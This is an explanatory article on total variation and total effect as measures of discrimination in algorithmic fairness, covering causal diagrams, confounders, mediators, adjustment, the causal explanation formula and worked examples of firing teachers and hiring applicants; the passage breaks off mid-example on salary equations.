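# Total effect and total variation as measures of discrimination in predictions

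## Two ways to measure a gap in predictions between groups

Total variation and total effect are two measures of discrimination in the predictions of a statistical model. Both are used in algorithmic fairness, the branch of computer science concerned with whether automated decisions treat social groups justly. Their formulas look almost alike, but they can give quite different numbers for the same model and the same people.

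Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and the model approves a smaller share of the women who apply than of the men. An auditor can measure this gap in two ways. The total variation is the difference between the approval rates of the women and the men who actually applied. The total effect is the difference between what the approval rate would be if every applicant were a woman and what it would be if every applicant were a man. The two measures can differ because the women and men who apply may also differ in ways that their sex did not cause, such as age. The same measures apply to software that screens job applications and to risk scores used by courts.

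### The terms

The *sensitive attribute*, A, is the characteristic being audited. In the bank's case it is sex; elsewhere it may be race or religion. By convention, a1 stands for the group thought to be disadvantaged (here women) and a0 for the comparison group (here men). Most of the literature simplifies A to two values in this way. The *prediction*, Ŷ, is the model's output, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The hat distinguishes it from Y, the actual outcome, such as whether the borrower repays. Many authors write Y without the hat for any decision, human or automatic, and the formulas below work the same way.

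A *causal diagram* shows each variable as a point and uses arrows to show which variables may influence which others. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a stock example about a lawn sprinkler. Arrows run from the time of year to the rainfall and to the hours the sprinkler is on, and from both of those to the slipperiness of the pavement. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since an arrow only allows for an influence. The sprinkler diagram has no arrow from the time of year to the pavement, so it assumes that the season makes pavements slippery only through rain and sprinklers.

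A *confounder*, Z, is a variable that is correlated with the attribute but not caused by it, and that influences the prediction. Suppose the women who apply to the bank are on average younger than the men, and the model gives older applicants better scores. Age will then lower the women's approval rate, even though being a woman does not make anyone younger. A *mediator*, W, is an effect of the attribute that influences the prediction. If employers pay women less because they are women, and the bank's model gives weight to income, then sex affects approval through income.

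Data don't come with variables labelled as confounders or mediators. The analyst decides which is which when drawing the arrows in the causal diagram, and competent analysts decide differently. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder in an analysis of race. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* has a toy loan model in which race influences zip code, which makes zip code a mediator. Both choices are defensible, because a neighbourhood can be seen as part of the background a person is born into along with their race, or as somewhere they ended up because of it. The total effect includes whatever passes through mediators and excludes whatever comes from confounders, so moving zip code from one role to the other may change the total effect even when the data stay the same, but it doesn't change the total variation.

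Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, supplied a template for such diagrams called the *standard fairness model*. The analyst classifies every variable as the attribute, a confounder, a mediator or the outcome. As Plečko and Bareinboim note, the analyst need not specify how the confounders influence one another, or how the mediators do, which saves a great deal of work. The template can fit any data because it rules out no pattern of association among the four categories. This is convenient, but it also means that no dataset could show an analyst that the classification was wrong.

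The last term is *intervention*. To intervene on a variable, written do(a), is to set its value from outside while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from observing the variable. Someone who sees a sprinkler running can infer something about the season, since people water their lawns in dry months, but someone who turns it on by hand learns nothing about the season. To represent the intervention in the diagram, the analyst deletes the arrows that point into the sprinkler, fixes its value, and keeps the rest.

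For the bank, do(a1) sets every applicant's sex to female. Ages do not change, because sex has no influence on age, but each income becomes what it would have been had the applicant been a woman. Plečko and Bareinboim remark that no one intends to carry out such an operation literally. They treat it as a calculation inside a model, although critics dispute whether a model can coherently set race or sex.

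### The formulas and their names

With these terms the two measures take one line each. The total variation is

TV = P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ=1 | a0)

where the vertical bar means "among those who have". It is the approval rate among the women minus the approval rate among the men. The total effect is

TE = P(Ŷ=1 | do(a1)) − P(Ŷ=1 | do(a0))

which is the approval rate if all applicants were women minus the rate if all were men. Only the "do" distinguishes the formulas. Zhang and Bareinboim describe TV as a matter of passively observing the attribute change and TE as a matter of physically controlling it. TE covers every route by which the attribute influences the prediction, whether directly or through mediators such as income. TV covers those routes and the contribution of confounders as well, all in one figure.

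Both measures have several names. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, list statistical parity, demographic parity and risk difference as other names for TV. They have also called it "total variance", although it is not a variance. Strictly, statistical parity and demographic parity are conditions that a model meets when TV is zero, and TV measures how far the model is from meeting them. TE is also called the average causal effect or, for a yes/no outcome, the average treatment effect. The term "treatment" comes from medicine, and here the attribute takes the place of the drug in a clinical trial. "Risk difference" can be ambiguous because epidemiologists also use "causal risk difference" to mean TE.

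TV as defined here can be positive or negative. It is negative if the bank approves a smaller share of women than of men. For a model that flags people as likely to reoffend, Ŷ=1 is the unwelcome result, so a positive TV means that group a1 fares worse. Some fairness tests ignore the sign and check only whether the absolute difference is below a threshold. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi point out in a companion survey, *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), that these tests cannot show which group is discriminated against.

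TV can be negative, which also distinguishes it from "total variation distance" in probability theory. That distance is the largest gap, over all events, between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it is never negative. For a yes/no prediction, it equals the absolute value of TV, so a TV of −0.1 corresponds to a distance of 0.1. With three possible outcomes (approve, refuse, refer to a clerk), the two can differ in size, because fairness researchers calculate TV for one chosen outcome at a time, while the distance takes account of all of them.

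The measures also require different information. An auditor can calculate TV from two columns of data, the attribute and the prediction. TE would normally come from a randomised experiment, but nobody can fully randomise the sex or race of loan applicants, so the auditor has to use recorded data and a causal diagram. Even then, some diagrams, notably those with an unrecorded confounder, may not give TE a unique value. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the data and the diagram together determine its value.

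### Where the pair comes from

The total effect is much older than its use in fairness research. Its modern notation owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines it in terms of the probability of a response when an external intervention sets the cause. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. The total effect includes the effect of the aspirin, so it measures how much the drug benefits the population as a whole, given people's existing aspirin habits.

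The same paper sets the total effect aside when it discusses discrimination in hiring. Pearl argues that such lawsuits are about whether sex directly influences the hiring decision, not whether it influences applicants' qualifications. He quotes a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asks whether the employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. By that standard, a total effect that ran entirely through qualifications would not be evidence against the employer.

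The total effect nevertheless entered the computer-science literature on discrimination. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, start from the total causal effect and narrow it to effects along chosen paths, which they use to define direct and indirect discrimination. Two years later, Zhang and Bareinboim presented both TV and TE as measures of discrimination, crediting the use of TE to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. They classed both under what American law calls *disparate impact*, where a rule that looks neutral has worse results for a protected group. The contrasting doctrine, *disparate treatment*, concerns decisions that use the protected attribute itself.

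Zhang and Bareinboim treated TV as the disparity to be explained and did not recommend replacing it with TE. They criticized earlier causal work for concentrating on total effects and so missing disparities that arise through confounders. They had in mind redlining, in which lenders and insurers deny services to certain districts whose racial makeup differs from that of other districts. If location counts as a confounder, TE does not capture redlining at all. They divided TV into direct, indirect and spurious parts, where the spurious part comes from confounders.

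Makhlouf and colleagues, by contrast, lean toward TE. They call it the causal version of TV, and they think TV's main limitation is that it is purely statistical and so insensitive to how the data were generated. The disagreement is over which disparities an auditor should count. An auditor who holds a bank responsible for every disparity in its approvals, whatever the source, has reason to start from TV. One who holds the bank responsible only for disparities caused by an applicant's sex or race has reason to prefer TE, and one who accepts Pearl's reading of the law will find even TE too broad.

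Makhlouf and colleagues write that, intuitively, total variation (TV) reflects the difference in proportions "in the current cohort", while total effect (TE) reflects the difference "in the entire population". The companion survey contains the same sentence, applied to predictions.

TV and TE concern the same set of people, although a quick reading of the wording could suggest that TV describes a sample and TE extrapolates from it to the wider population. Neither formula supports that reading. In the companion survey, Makhlouf and colleagues explain the two kinds of probability by comparing the hiring rate among female applicants with the hiring rate if all the candidates had been female. The candidates are the same in both cases. Their worked examples also calculate both measures from a single list of applicants.

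Other authors distinguish observing from intervening by whether the comparison uses parts of a population or all of it. For Kaddour and colleagues, observing a value means restricting attention to the sub-population that happens to have it, while intervening means reasoning about the total population. Scientifically Sound's *Causation 1c* (2022), a teaching note that adapts a figure from an epidemiology textbook, makes the same contrast. It says that association compares one part of a population with another, while causation compares the whole population under exposure with the whole population without it. On this reading, "the entire population" means all the bank's applicants, women and men together, under each assignment in turn. "The current cohort" is also loose, since each of the two rates in TV describes only one group within it. Whether a figure for one bank's applicants holds for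 anyone else is a separate question, for TV as much as for TE.

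## Why the two measures differ: who is being averaged over

### One sum over people for each measure

Plečko and Bareinboim write TV and TE as sums over individual people, and in that form it is easy to see where the two part company. They start from the *unit*, u, which is one person together with all the background facts that the causal model takes as given. A unit leaves nothing to chance: the mechanisms of the causal model turn u into that person's sex, age, income and prediction. Let y(u) be the prediction that u actually gets, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let y_a1(u) be the prediction that u would get if assigned to a1, and y_a0(u) the prediction under a0. P(u) is u's share of all the applicants, and P(u | a1) is u's share of the applicants in group a1. Then

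TV = Σ_u y(u) [P(u | a1) − P(u | a0)]

TE = Σ_u [y_a1(u) − y_a0(u)] P(u)

Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to the bank. TV compares different people under the same mechanisms, using each applicant's actual prediction, with a weight of 1/400 for each woman and −1/600 for each man. TE compares each applicant with themselves, using two predictions, one as a woman and one as a man, and gives each of the 1,000 applicants a weight of 1/1,000.

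TV includes the effect of sex on the predictions as well as differences in who belongs to each group. The formula can obscure this because only the weights differ between the groups, but each y(u) already includes the effect of u's own sex. If the bank's model deducts points from every woman, the deduction lowers the women's predictions and so contributes to TV.

### When the confounders are on record

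An auditor never sees both y_a1(u) and y_a0(u) for one applicant, so the sum for TE can't be calculated directly. TE can still be calculated if the data include every confounder. Suppose age is the only confounder. Among applicants aged 30, the men and women don't differ in age, so any gap in their approval rates is an effect of sex. Plečko and Bareinboim state this generally: the spurious effect is zero within one level of the confounders. TV and TE therefore agree for the 30-year-olds and for the 50-year-olds, and differ only when the auditor combines the ages into one figure.

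Write r1(z) for the approval rate among women aged z, and r0(z) for the rate among men of that age. The measures become

TV = Σ_z r1(z) P(z | a1) − Σ_z r0(z) P(z | a0)

TE = Σ_z [r1(z) − r0(z)] P(z)

TV averages the women's rates over the women's age distribution and the men's rates over the men's. TE averages both over the age distribution of all applicants, which statisticians call *adjustment*. Income appears in neither formula because r1(z) and r0(z) are already averages over the incomes of women and men of age z. Both measures therefore include any effect of sex that operates through income.

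The weights are easy to get wrong. In an example about the firing of teachers, Makhlouf and colleagues calculate TV with P(a | z), the share of teachers at each level of the confounder who belong to the group. The formula requires P(z | a), the share of the group at that level. Their answer is correct only because the two groups are equally common, as are the two levels of the confounder.

Subtracting one measure from the other gives the gap:

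TV − TE = Σ_z r1(z) [P(z | a1) − P(z)] − Σ_z r0(z) [P(z | a0) − P(z)]

The first sum is the part of the women's approval rate that they owe to having different ages from applicants at large, and the second is the same for the men. The age distribution of all applicants is itself a mixture of the two groups', P(z) = P(a1) P(z | a1) + P(a0) P(z | a0). Substituting this into the gap and collecting terms leaves

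TV − TE = Σ_z [P(a0) r1(z) + P(a1) r0(z)] × [P(z | a1) − P(z | a0)]

The right-hand bracket is positive at ages more common among the women than among the men, and the left-hand bracket is a blend of the two approval rates at that age. If the women cluster at ages where approvals are rare, the gap is negative, and the women look worse off under TV than under TE. If the two groups have the same age distribution, the gap is zero. It is also zero if the blended rate is the same at every age, because the right-hand brackets sum to zero. So age can make the measures differ only if it differs between the sexes and also matters to the prediction, which matches the definition of a confounder.

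TE is a weighted average of the age-by-age gaps, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. TV has no such limit, because it is the difference between two averages that use different weights. TV can show a gap in favour of men even if the bank's model favours women at every age, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

Adjustment, however, requires applicants of both sexes at each age, which Plečko and Bareinboim call the *positivity assumption*. If men of 75 apply but no women of that age do, the data contain no value for r1(75), and the auditor can calculate TE only by guessing one. TV does not need the missing rate, since that rate has zero weight in the women's average.

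### Baseline differences and unequal effects

There is another way to write the gap that holds whether or not the confounders are on record. It requires total effects for one group at a time. Write P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) for the approval rate that the women who applied would have had as men. The subscript gives the hypothetical assignment, and the letter after the bar gives the group that these people really belong to. The *group-specific total effects* are then

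E1 = P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1)

E0 = P(Ŷ_a1=1 | a0) − P(Ŷ=1 | a0)

E1 is the effect of being a woman on the women's approval rate, and E0 is the effect that being a woman would have on the men's approval rate. Statisticians call E1 the *effect of treatment on the treated*, and some fairness researchers use it as a criterion. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes two criteria, FACE ("fair on average causal effect"), which holds when TE is zero, and FACT, its counterpart "on the treated", which holds when E1 is zero.

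To get from these effects to the gap, take TV and insert the women's hypothetical rate as men, once with a minus sign and once with a plus:

TV = [P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1)] + [P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ=1 | a0)]

The left-hand bracket is E1. Call the right-hand bracket B, the *baseline difference*. This step is an instance of a theorem of Plečko and Bareinboim, who show that any such comparison splits into one part where the people stay the same and another where the assignment does. TE, meanwhile, is an average over both groups, so it equals P(a1) E1 + P(a0) E0. Subtracting this from TV = E1 + B gives

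TV − TE = B + P(a0) × (E1 − E0)

The baseline difference is the gap that would remain between the two groups if everyone were a man. In the bank's case, the women would still be younger, and the model would still approve fewer of them. The other term arises because TV includes the effect of sex on the women only, while TE averages it over women and men. Suppose the model's penalty for being a woman is largest for young applicants. The women who apply are mostly young, so their average penalty is larger than the men's would be if they were women. TV then includes a larger penalty than TE, even apart from any baseline difference. Makhlouf and colleagues attribute the distinction between these two sources of error, baseline differences and "treatment effect bias", to the potential-outcome tradition in statistics. In their list of 24 job applicants, TV is 0 and TE is 1/8. TV minus TE is therefore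 −1/8, made up of a baseline difference of −1/12 and −1/24 from unequal effects.

When the disadvantaged group is small, P(a0) is large. If one applicant in ten belongs to a minority, nine-tenths of the weight in TE falls on E0, the effect that belonging to the minority would have on members of the majority. An auditor who wants to know how much the minority's own members lose by belonging to it should report E1, because TE can be close to zero even when E1 is large, and TV equals E1 only when the baseline difference is zero.

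When the confounders are on record, E1 and E0 use the same age-by-age gaps as TE and differ from it only in the weights.

| Measure | What the auditor averages | Ages that supply the weights |
|---|---|---|
| TV | r1(z) and r0(z) separately | the women's for r1, the men's for r0 |
| TE | r1(z) − r0(z) | all applicants' |
| E1 | r1(z) − r0(z) | the women's |
| E0 | r1(z) − r0(z) | the men's |

Plečko and Bareinboim class the baseline difference as a purely counterfactual quantity, which requires stronger assumptions than an experiment does. When the attribute has only two values, however, an auditor can calculate it by combining an experiment with ordinary records on the same population. The approval rate if everyone were a man is P(a1) P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) + P(a0) P(Ŷ=1 | a0). The experiment supplies this overall rate, and the records supply the group shares and the men's actual rate. The only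 unknown left is the rate at which women would be approved if they were men, so the auditor can solve for it.

### When TV equals TE

The two measures are equal when no non-causal path between the attribute and the prediction is open. A path here is any chain of arrows in the causal diagram, whichever way the arrows point. It is causal if every arrow leads from the attribute towards the prediction. A path through a common cause, such as a shared history behind sex and age, is open and produces an association between its two ends. A path through a common effect is closed, unless the data include only people with certain values of that effect. Carey and Wu give the simplest sufficient condition, which is that no arrow points into the attribute. TE then equals the plain risk difference. (Their result assumes that the diagram leaves out no hidden common cause.)

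The two measures can also be equal because their differences cancel out. The women who apply may be younger than the men, which lowers their approvals, but also more likely to live in a region to which the model gives higher scores. Age and region are then both confounders, but their contributions may sum to zero. A negative baseline difference may also offset a positive value of P(a0) × (E1 − E0). A gap of zero therefore does not imply that each term is zero.

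A difference between TV and TE therefore shows that a non-causal path is open, but if they are equal, such paths may be absent or their effects may cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure *admissible* for a mechanism if the measure must be zero whenever the mechanism is absent. An admissible measure can still be zero when the mechanism is present. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but an auditor with a few thousand records cannot tell it from near cancellation.

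Adjusting the raw gap for the recorded confounders gives TE only if the auditor has recorded every confounder. Auditors often find it reassuring when this adjustment hardly changes the gap, but a small change is just as compatible with a strong unrecorded confounder.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Zhang and Bareinboim call their 2018 division of TV into direct, indirect and spurious parts the *causal explanation formula*. It comes in two versions. Let SE, IE and DE stand for the spurious, indirect and direct effects, let an arrow show the direction of the change, and let the letter after the bar name the group whose members supply the average. Then

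TV = SE(a0→a1) + IE(a0→a1 | a1) − DE(a1→a0 | a1)

TV = DE(a0→a1 | a0) − IE(a1→a0 | a0) − SE(a1→a0)

The minus signs appear because an effect measured backwards, from a1 to a0, has to change sign before it can be added to a sum that runs from a0 to a1. Kaddour and colleagues put the first version into words: the disparity that group a1 experiences equals the spurious disparity, plus the advantage it loses through indirect discrimination, minus the advantage it would have gained without direct discrimination. When direct discrimination harms the group, the last term lowers TV.

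Both versions are easier to follow as a series of approval rates that starts with the men's actual rate and ends with the women's, changing one thing at each step. The part named in brackets is the difference between each rate and the one before it.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The men as they are | The men as they are |
| Next | The women, had they been men (spurious) | The men, with the model treating them as women but their incomes unchanged (direct) |
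| Next | The women, with the model treating them as men but the incomes they have as women (indirect) | The men, had they been women, with the incomes that would follow (indirect) |
| End | The women as they are (direct) | The women as they are (spurious) |

Neither version contains TE. In the first version, the spurious step is the baseline difference B, and the direct and indirect steps add up to E1. In the second version, the direct and indirect steps add up to E0, and the spurious step compares the groups as if everyone were a woman.

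The total is always TV, but the parts can differ between the two versions. Suppose the bank's model adds less to a woman's prediction than to a man's for each extra pound of income. The direct step is then larger for people with high incomes, so its size depends on whose incomes the auditor holds fixed. The size of the indirect step depends on whether the model applies the men's rate or the women's. The order makes no difference in an additive model, where each variable contributes the same amount whatever the others are, but few modern prediction models are additive. Carey and Wu report a related result about effects along chosen paths, that the direct and indirect effects need not sum to the effect along both sets of paths together.

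Plečko and Bareinboim add a version for the whole population, in which TE is the sum of a direct and an indirect part, and the remainder, TV − TE, counts as spurious. The spurious part of one TV therefore has three defensible values. Readers learn little from an audit that reports "four points of the gap are spurious" unless it also states the order and the group. The two versions from 2018 have the advantage of averaging over one group at a time. Plečko and Bareinboim prefer such measures because effects that cancel across the whole population may still show up within a group.

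Calculating all the parts also requires more complete data than calculating TE. An unrecorded trait, such as skill with paperwork, might raise people's incomes and also improve their loan applications. The auditor then cannot distinguish the trait's influence from that of income, and so cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect effect. But if the trait is unrelated to sex and age, the auditor can still calculate TE and the spurious part with the formulas above. An unrecorded common cause of the attribute and the prediction, however, makes all of these quantities unidentifiable.

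When the data do not determine a single value, they may still determine a range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) bounds the three parts, combines the bounds using the first version of the formula, and finds that the observed TV falls inside the resulting range in all three cases it examines. Because the formula is an identity, this result checks that the bounds are consistent with the data, but does not favour one order over the other.

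The split matters most when someone has trained a model to make TV zero. Cancellation then results from training rather than chance, because any combination of parts that sums to zero meets the training goal, including a direct effect against women that offsets a spurious advantage. For linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the direct, indirect and spurious effects will almost never all be zero when training forces TV to zero. Forcing TE to zero would leave a smaller version of this problem, since the direct and indirect effects can still offset each other.

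### What "cohort" and "population" can mean

Read correctly, "cohort" and "population" in the summary by Makhlouf and colleagues refer to two sets of weights. The cohort weights, P(u | a1) and P(u | a0), each cover one group of applicants, while the population weights, P(u), cover all of them.

The difference between TV and TE does not shrink with more data, so it is not sampling error that comes from measuring a sample instead of the whole population. As the number of applicants grows, the observed TV approaches the population's TV, which still differs from the population's TE by the same amount. Plečko and Bareinboim point out more generally that no purely statistical measure of fairness can show which causal mechanisms produced a disparity, even with unlimited data.

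Sampling error affects both measures, though not equally. Estimating TV takes only two proportions. For TE, the simplest estimator that Plečko and Bareinboim describe divides each applicant's result by the estimated probability that someone of that age has that applicant's sex. If one applicant in fifty at some age is a woman, her result is multiplied by fifty, and a few such applicants can shift the estimate substantially. *Doubly robust* estimators add a model of the approval rates and converge on the right answer if either that model or the model of sex given age is correct. None of these methods removes the error from a missing confounder, which does not shrink as the number of applicants grows.

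The remaining reading is selection, where the people in the records may not be the people the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. Suppose age and sex are unrelated in the city that the bank serves, but its advertising attracts young women and older men. Age and sex are then associated among the applicants, even though they have no common cause. Plečko and Bareinboim analyse a diagram of this kind and show that TV splits into parts with the same values as if a common cause had produced the association. Only the interpretation of the spurious part changes, from confounding to selection.

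That change of interpretation matters for conclusions about the city. If every resident applied, the women and men would have the same ages, and TV would equal TE. Among the actual applicants, TV and TE differ, and both may differ from the city's figure. The applicants' TE averages over the applicants' ages, so an auditor who wants the city's TE has to replace P(z) with the city's age distribution. This works only if, at each age, women who apply would fare the same under the model as women who don't, and likewise for men.

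## Constructed cases in which the measures disagree, or agree and mislead

In an invented case, the author sets every probability, so anyone can calculate both measures exactly and compare them with the mechanism behind the figures, which auditors of real models can never do.

### Teachers and the classes they teach

Makhlouf and colleagues imagine software that decides which teachers a school district should fire at the end of the year. Unusually, the sensitive attribute is the level of the class a teacher receives at the start of the year, either weak (a1) or strong (a0), rather than a trait of the teacher. A district could assign classes at random, so do(a1) is easier to picture here than for sex or race.

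The confounder is the neighbourhood. Half of the teachers work in low-income neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes are weak, and half in high-income ones, where 80% are strong. The software also takes the neighbourhood into account. For a district with 1,000 teachers, the probabilities that Makhlouf and colleagues chose give these figures:

| Neighbourhood | Class | Teachers | Firing rate | Firings |
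|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Weak | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Low income | Strong | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| High income | Weak | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| High income | Strong | 400 | 6.75% | 27 |

The software fires 29 of the 500 teachers with weak classes and 29 of the 500 with strong ones. Both rates are 5.8%, so TV is 0.

TE compares firing rates when every teacher stays at her school and only the class changes. If everyone had a weak class, the software would fire 1% of the 500 teachers in low-income neighbourhoods and 25% of the 500 in high-income ones, for a total of 130 firings, or 13%. If everyone had a strong class, the rate would be 4.4%. TE is therefore 8.6 percentage points, and a weak class roughly triples the average teacher's risk. TV does not reflect this because most teachers with weak classes work in low-income neighbourhoods, where the software fires hardly anyone.

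The group-specific effects confirm the result. If the 500 teachers with weak classes had taught strong ones, their firing rate would have been 2.95% instead of 5.8%, so the weak classes raised their rate by 2.85 points. The 2.95% is 2.85 points below the rate for the teachers who had strong classes, so the baseline difference is −2.85 points and cancels the effect in TV. If the teachers with strong classes had taught weak ones, their rate would have risen from 5.8% to 20.2%, an effect of 14.4 points. The average of 2.85 and 14.4 is 8.6.

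So most of the TE is harm that teachers who now have strong classes would suffer. A district that plans to reshuffle its classes needs to know about that harm. A union that wants to know how much weak classes have harmed the teachers who have them should use 2.85.

TE also depends heavily on a few teachers. If everyone had a weak class, 130 would be fired, 125 of them in high-income neighbourhoods. The 125 comes from applying a 25% firing rate to all 500 teachers there, but that rate is based on only the 100 who had weak classes. If the software had fired 20 of those 100 instead of 25, TE would be 6.1 points instead of 8.6.

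The table shows a gap of 18 points within the high-income neighbourhoods, and an auditor can find it without a causal diagram by comparing teachers in the same kind of neighbourhood. Makhlouf and colleagues' conclusion that any fairness measure based only on correlation will fail to detect a bias like this one is therefore too strong. The diagram gives the auditor a reason to compare within each kind of neighbourhood and to weight the results by the population's shares.

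The mix of neighbourhoods also matters. Suppose the software stays the same but 80% of the teachers work in low-income neighbourhoods. The correct firing rates are then 2.4% for teachers with weak classes and 4.4% for those with strong ones. TV is −2.0 points and TE is +2.9 points, so the two measures disagree about which group is worse off. The mistaken weights that Makhlouf and colleagues use for TV would still give 5.8% for both groups.

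TV and TE also have opposite signs in a simulated hiring case from *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022). The employer hires 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives, so TV is −8.4 points, but the estimated TE is +2.7 points. The direct effect of being liberal is −11.7 points, which liberals more than offset by doing more community service, which the employer values. Binkyte and colleagues attribute the negative TV to the liberals' lower socio-economic status. However, the printed equations for the simulation draw status and political belief independently. Without confounding, TV and TE should be equal apart from sampling and estimation error, so these equations cannot explain the gap. The teacher case is better evidence because a reader can check every figure by hand.

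### Twenty-four job applicants

In the second example from Makhlouf and colleagues, 12 women and 12 men apply for jobs with either flexible or fixed hours.

| Job type | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Fixed hours | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| All jobs | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

TV is again 0. To calculate TE, Makhlouf and colleagues add a column with an invented outcome for each applicant had they been of the other sex. The employer would then hire 12 of the 24 applicants if all were women and 9 if all were men, which gives a TE of 1/8 in favour of women. Adjusting for job type also gives 1/8, because the gap in hiring rates is 0 for flexible jobs and 1/4 for fixed ones, and half of the applicants apply for each.

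But Makhlouf and colleagues also say that most of the women apply for flexible jobs "for family reasons". If being a woman leads an applicant to choose flexible hours, then job type is a mediator, and an intervention on sex also changes job type. A woman assigned to be a man would choose among jobs as men do. Nothing in the example influences sex, so there is no confounder, and TE and TV are equal, both 0.

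The 1/8 is then a direct effect, which measures how much better women would do than men if everyone's job type stayed the same. The invented column fits this reading. As men, the 12 women would have got only 4 jobs, while the real men got 5. This is to be expected if these women had still applied mainly for flexible jobs, which are harder to get.

At the men's hiring rates, replacing the men's mix of job types with the women's lowers the chance of a job by 1/12. This difference counts towards TE as an indirect effect if job type is a mediator, but is a baseline difference outside TE if job type is a confounder. The −1/12 offsets a direct effect of +1/12, which is what the women gain, given the jobs they apply for. For the men's mix of jobs, the direct effect would be 1/6, and the 1/8 is the average over both mixes.

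The reported TE could be defended if the women in the sample happened to live in towns where most vacancies have flexible hours. Job type would then reflect where people live, and adjusting for it would be right. One might also argue that applicants are responsible for their own choices, so the employer should not answer for them. That is a good reason to report the direct effect, but not to call it a total effect.

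Makhlouf and colleagues liken the example to the Berkeley admissions data, in which women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Binkyte and colleagues, who share an author with the survey, treat department as a mediator in the Berkeley data. They write that comparing overall rates captures both the direct and indirect paths, while comparing rates within departments isolates the direct path. By the same logic, job type is a mediator in this example.

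### The error of adjusting for a mediator

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this mistake *over-control bias*. Controlling for a mediator blocks the influence that flows through it, leaving only part of the effect. The textbook warns that adjusting for anything that comes after the cause is almost always a bad idea, and that researchers may do it without noticing through how they collect data or define variables. For example, an auditor who studies only applicants for fixed-hours jobs has already adjusted for job type.

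The result may not be a valid direct effect. The textbook also describes *confounded mediator bias*, which arises when an unrecorded factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose that 4 of the women and 4 of the men among the 24 applicants are strongly committed to their careers, and that the data don't record this. The employer ignores both sex and job type, and hires three-quarters of the committed applicants and one-quarter of the rest. All the committed applicants choose fixed hours. The other 8 women all choose flexible hours, while the other 8 men split evenly between the two.

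These assumptions reproduce the table exactly. The 4 women who apply for fixed-hours jobs are all committed, and 3 of them succeed. Of the 8 men who apply, only half are committed, and 4 succeed. Among applicants for flexible jobs, nobody is committed, and one in four succeeds for both sexes. Sex has no effect on hiring here, either directly or through job type. Yet an auditor who adjusts for job type will find an advantage of 1/8 for women, because only the most committed women apply for fixed hours.

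TV and TE are both 0 in this version, and the auditor would have done better not to control for job type. Controlling for a variable that the attribute affects can remove a real disparity or create a false one, although auditors often feel safer with more controls.

Auditors face a related problem even if they don't draw causal diagrams. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, use the term *included-variable bias* for the distortion that comes from controlling for factors irrelevant to the decision. For example, if a bank's auditor controls for applicants' favourite shops, part of the gap between women and men may disappear, although shopping habits give the bank no good reason to refuse a loan. Jung and colleagues propose that the auditor first use all the data to estimate how useful each possible decision would be,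 and then compare the groups while controlling for that estimate alone. Finally, the auditor tests how far an unrecorded confounder could change the answer. They tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that the traditional tests can mislead. Unlike TE, their method aims to remove from the comparison the differences that justify a decision, whatever caused them.

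### Zeros that conceal an effect

In the teacher case, an auditor could avoid the mistake by reporting TE instead of TV, but that doesn't always help. Plečko and Bareinboim describe several imaginary start-ups in which one or both measures are 0 even though the company treats women and men differently, or they reach the same result in a way that is open to question.

The first start-up hires on sex, age and education. A doctorate improves everyone's chances equally, and averaged over education the hiring rates are as follows:

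| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants | 5% | 25% |
| Older applicants | 25% | 5% |

Half of the applicants are younger, so gaps of −20 and +20 points average out, and TE is 0. TV is also 0, even though age is a confounder. About 59% of the women are younger, compared with 41% of the men, and both groups have a hiring rate of about 13%. The age difference does not affect TV because the average of the women's and men's rates is 15% at either age, which is one of the conditions under which TV equals TE.

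An auditor who found that both measures were zero might reasonably stop there, but averaging over only the women who applied would reveal the problem. Plečko and Bareinboim calculate that these women were 3.6 points less likely to get a job than they would have been as men. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals the full 20 points. Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more *powerful* than another if it can be zero only when the other is also zero. In this sense, effects within age groups are more powerful than TE.

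A company can also use subgroups to defend itself. In a second version of the start-up, men have a 10-point advantage that applies only below a certain level of education. Sex does not influence education or anything else that matters to hiring, so TV and TE both equal the direct effect, 9.2 points against women. The company replies that it cares mainly about highly educated applicants, among whom the gap is 0. This is accurate, but those applicants are a small minority. An auditor who reports subgroups should report all of them, with their sizes.

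Splitting people into groups would not expose the problem in the next case, which is about salaries. Half of the start-up's new employees are women. They perform better than the men by one unit on some scale, and each unit of performance adds one unit of pay. But the executive who sets the salaries has an unconscious bias and pays men one unit extra. In symbols, with A equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, and with everything else about a person gathered in the two terms u,

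W = A + u_W

Y = W − A + u_Y

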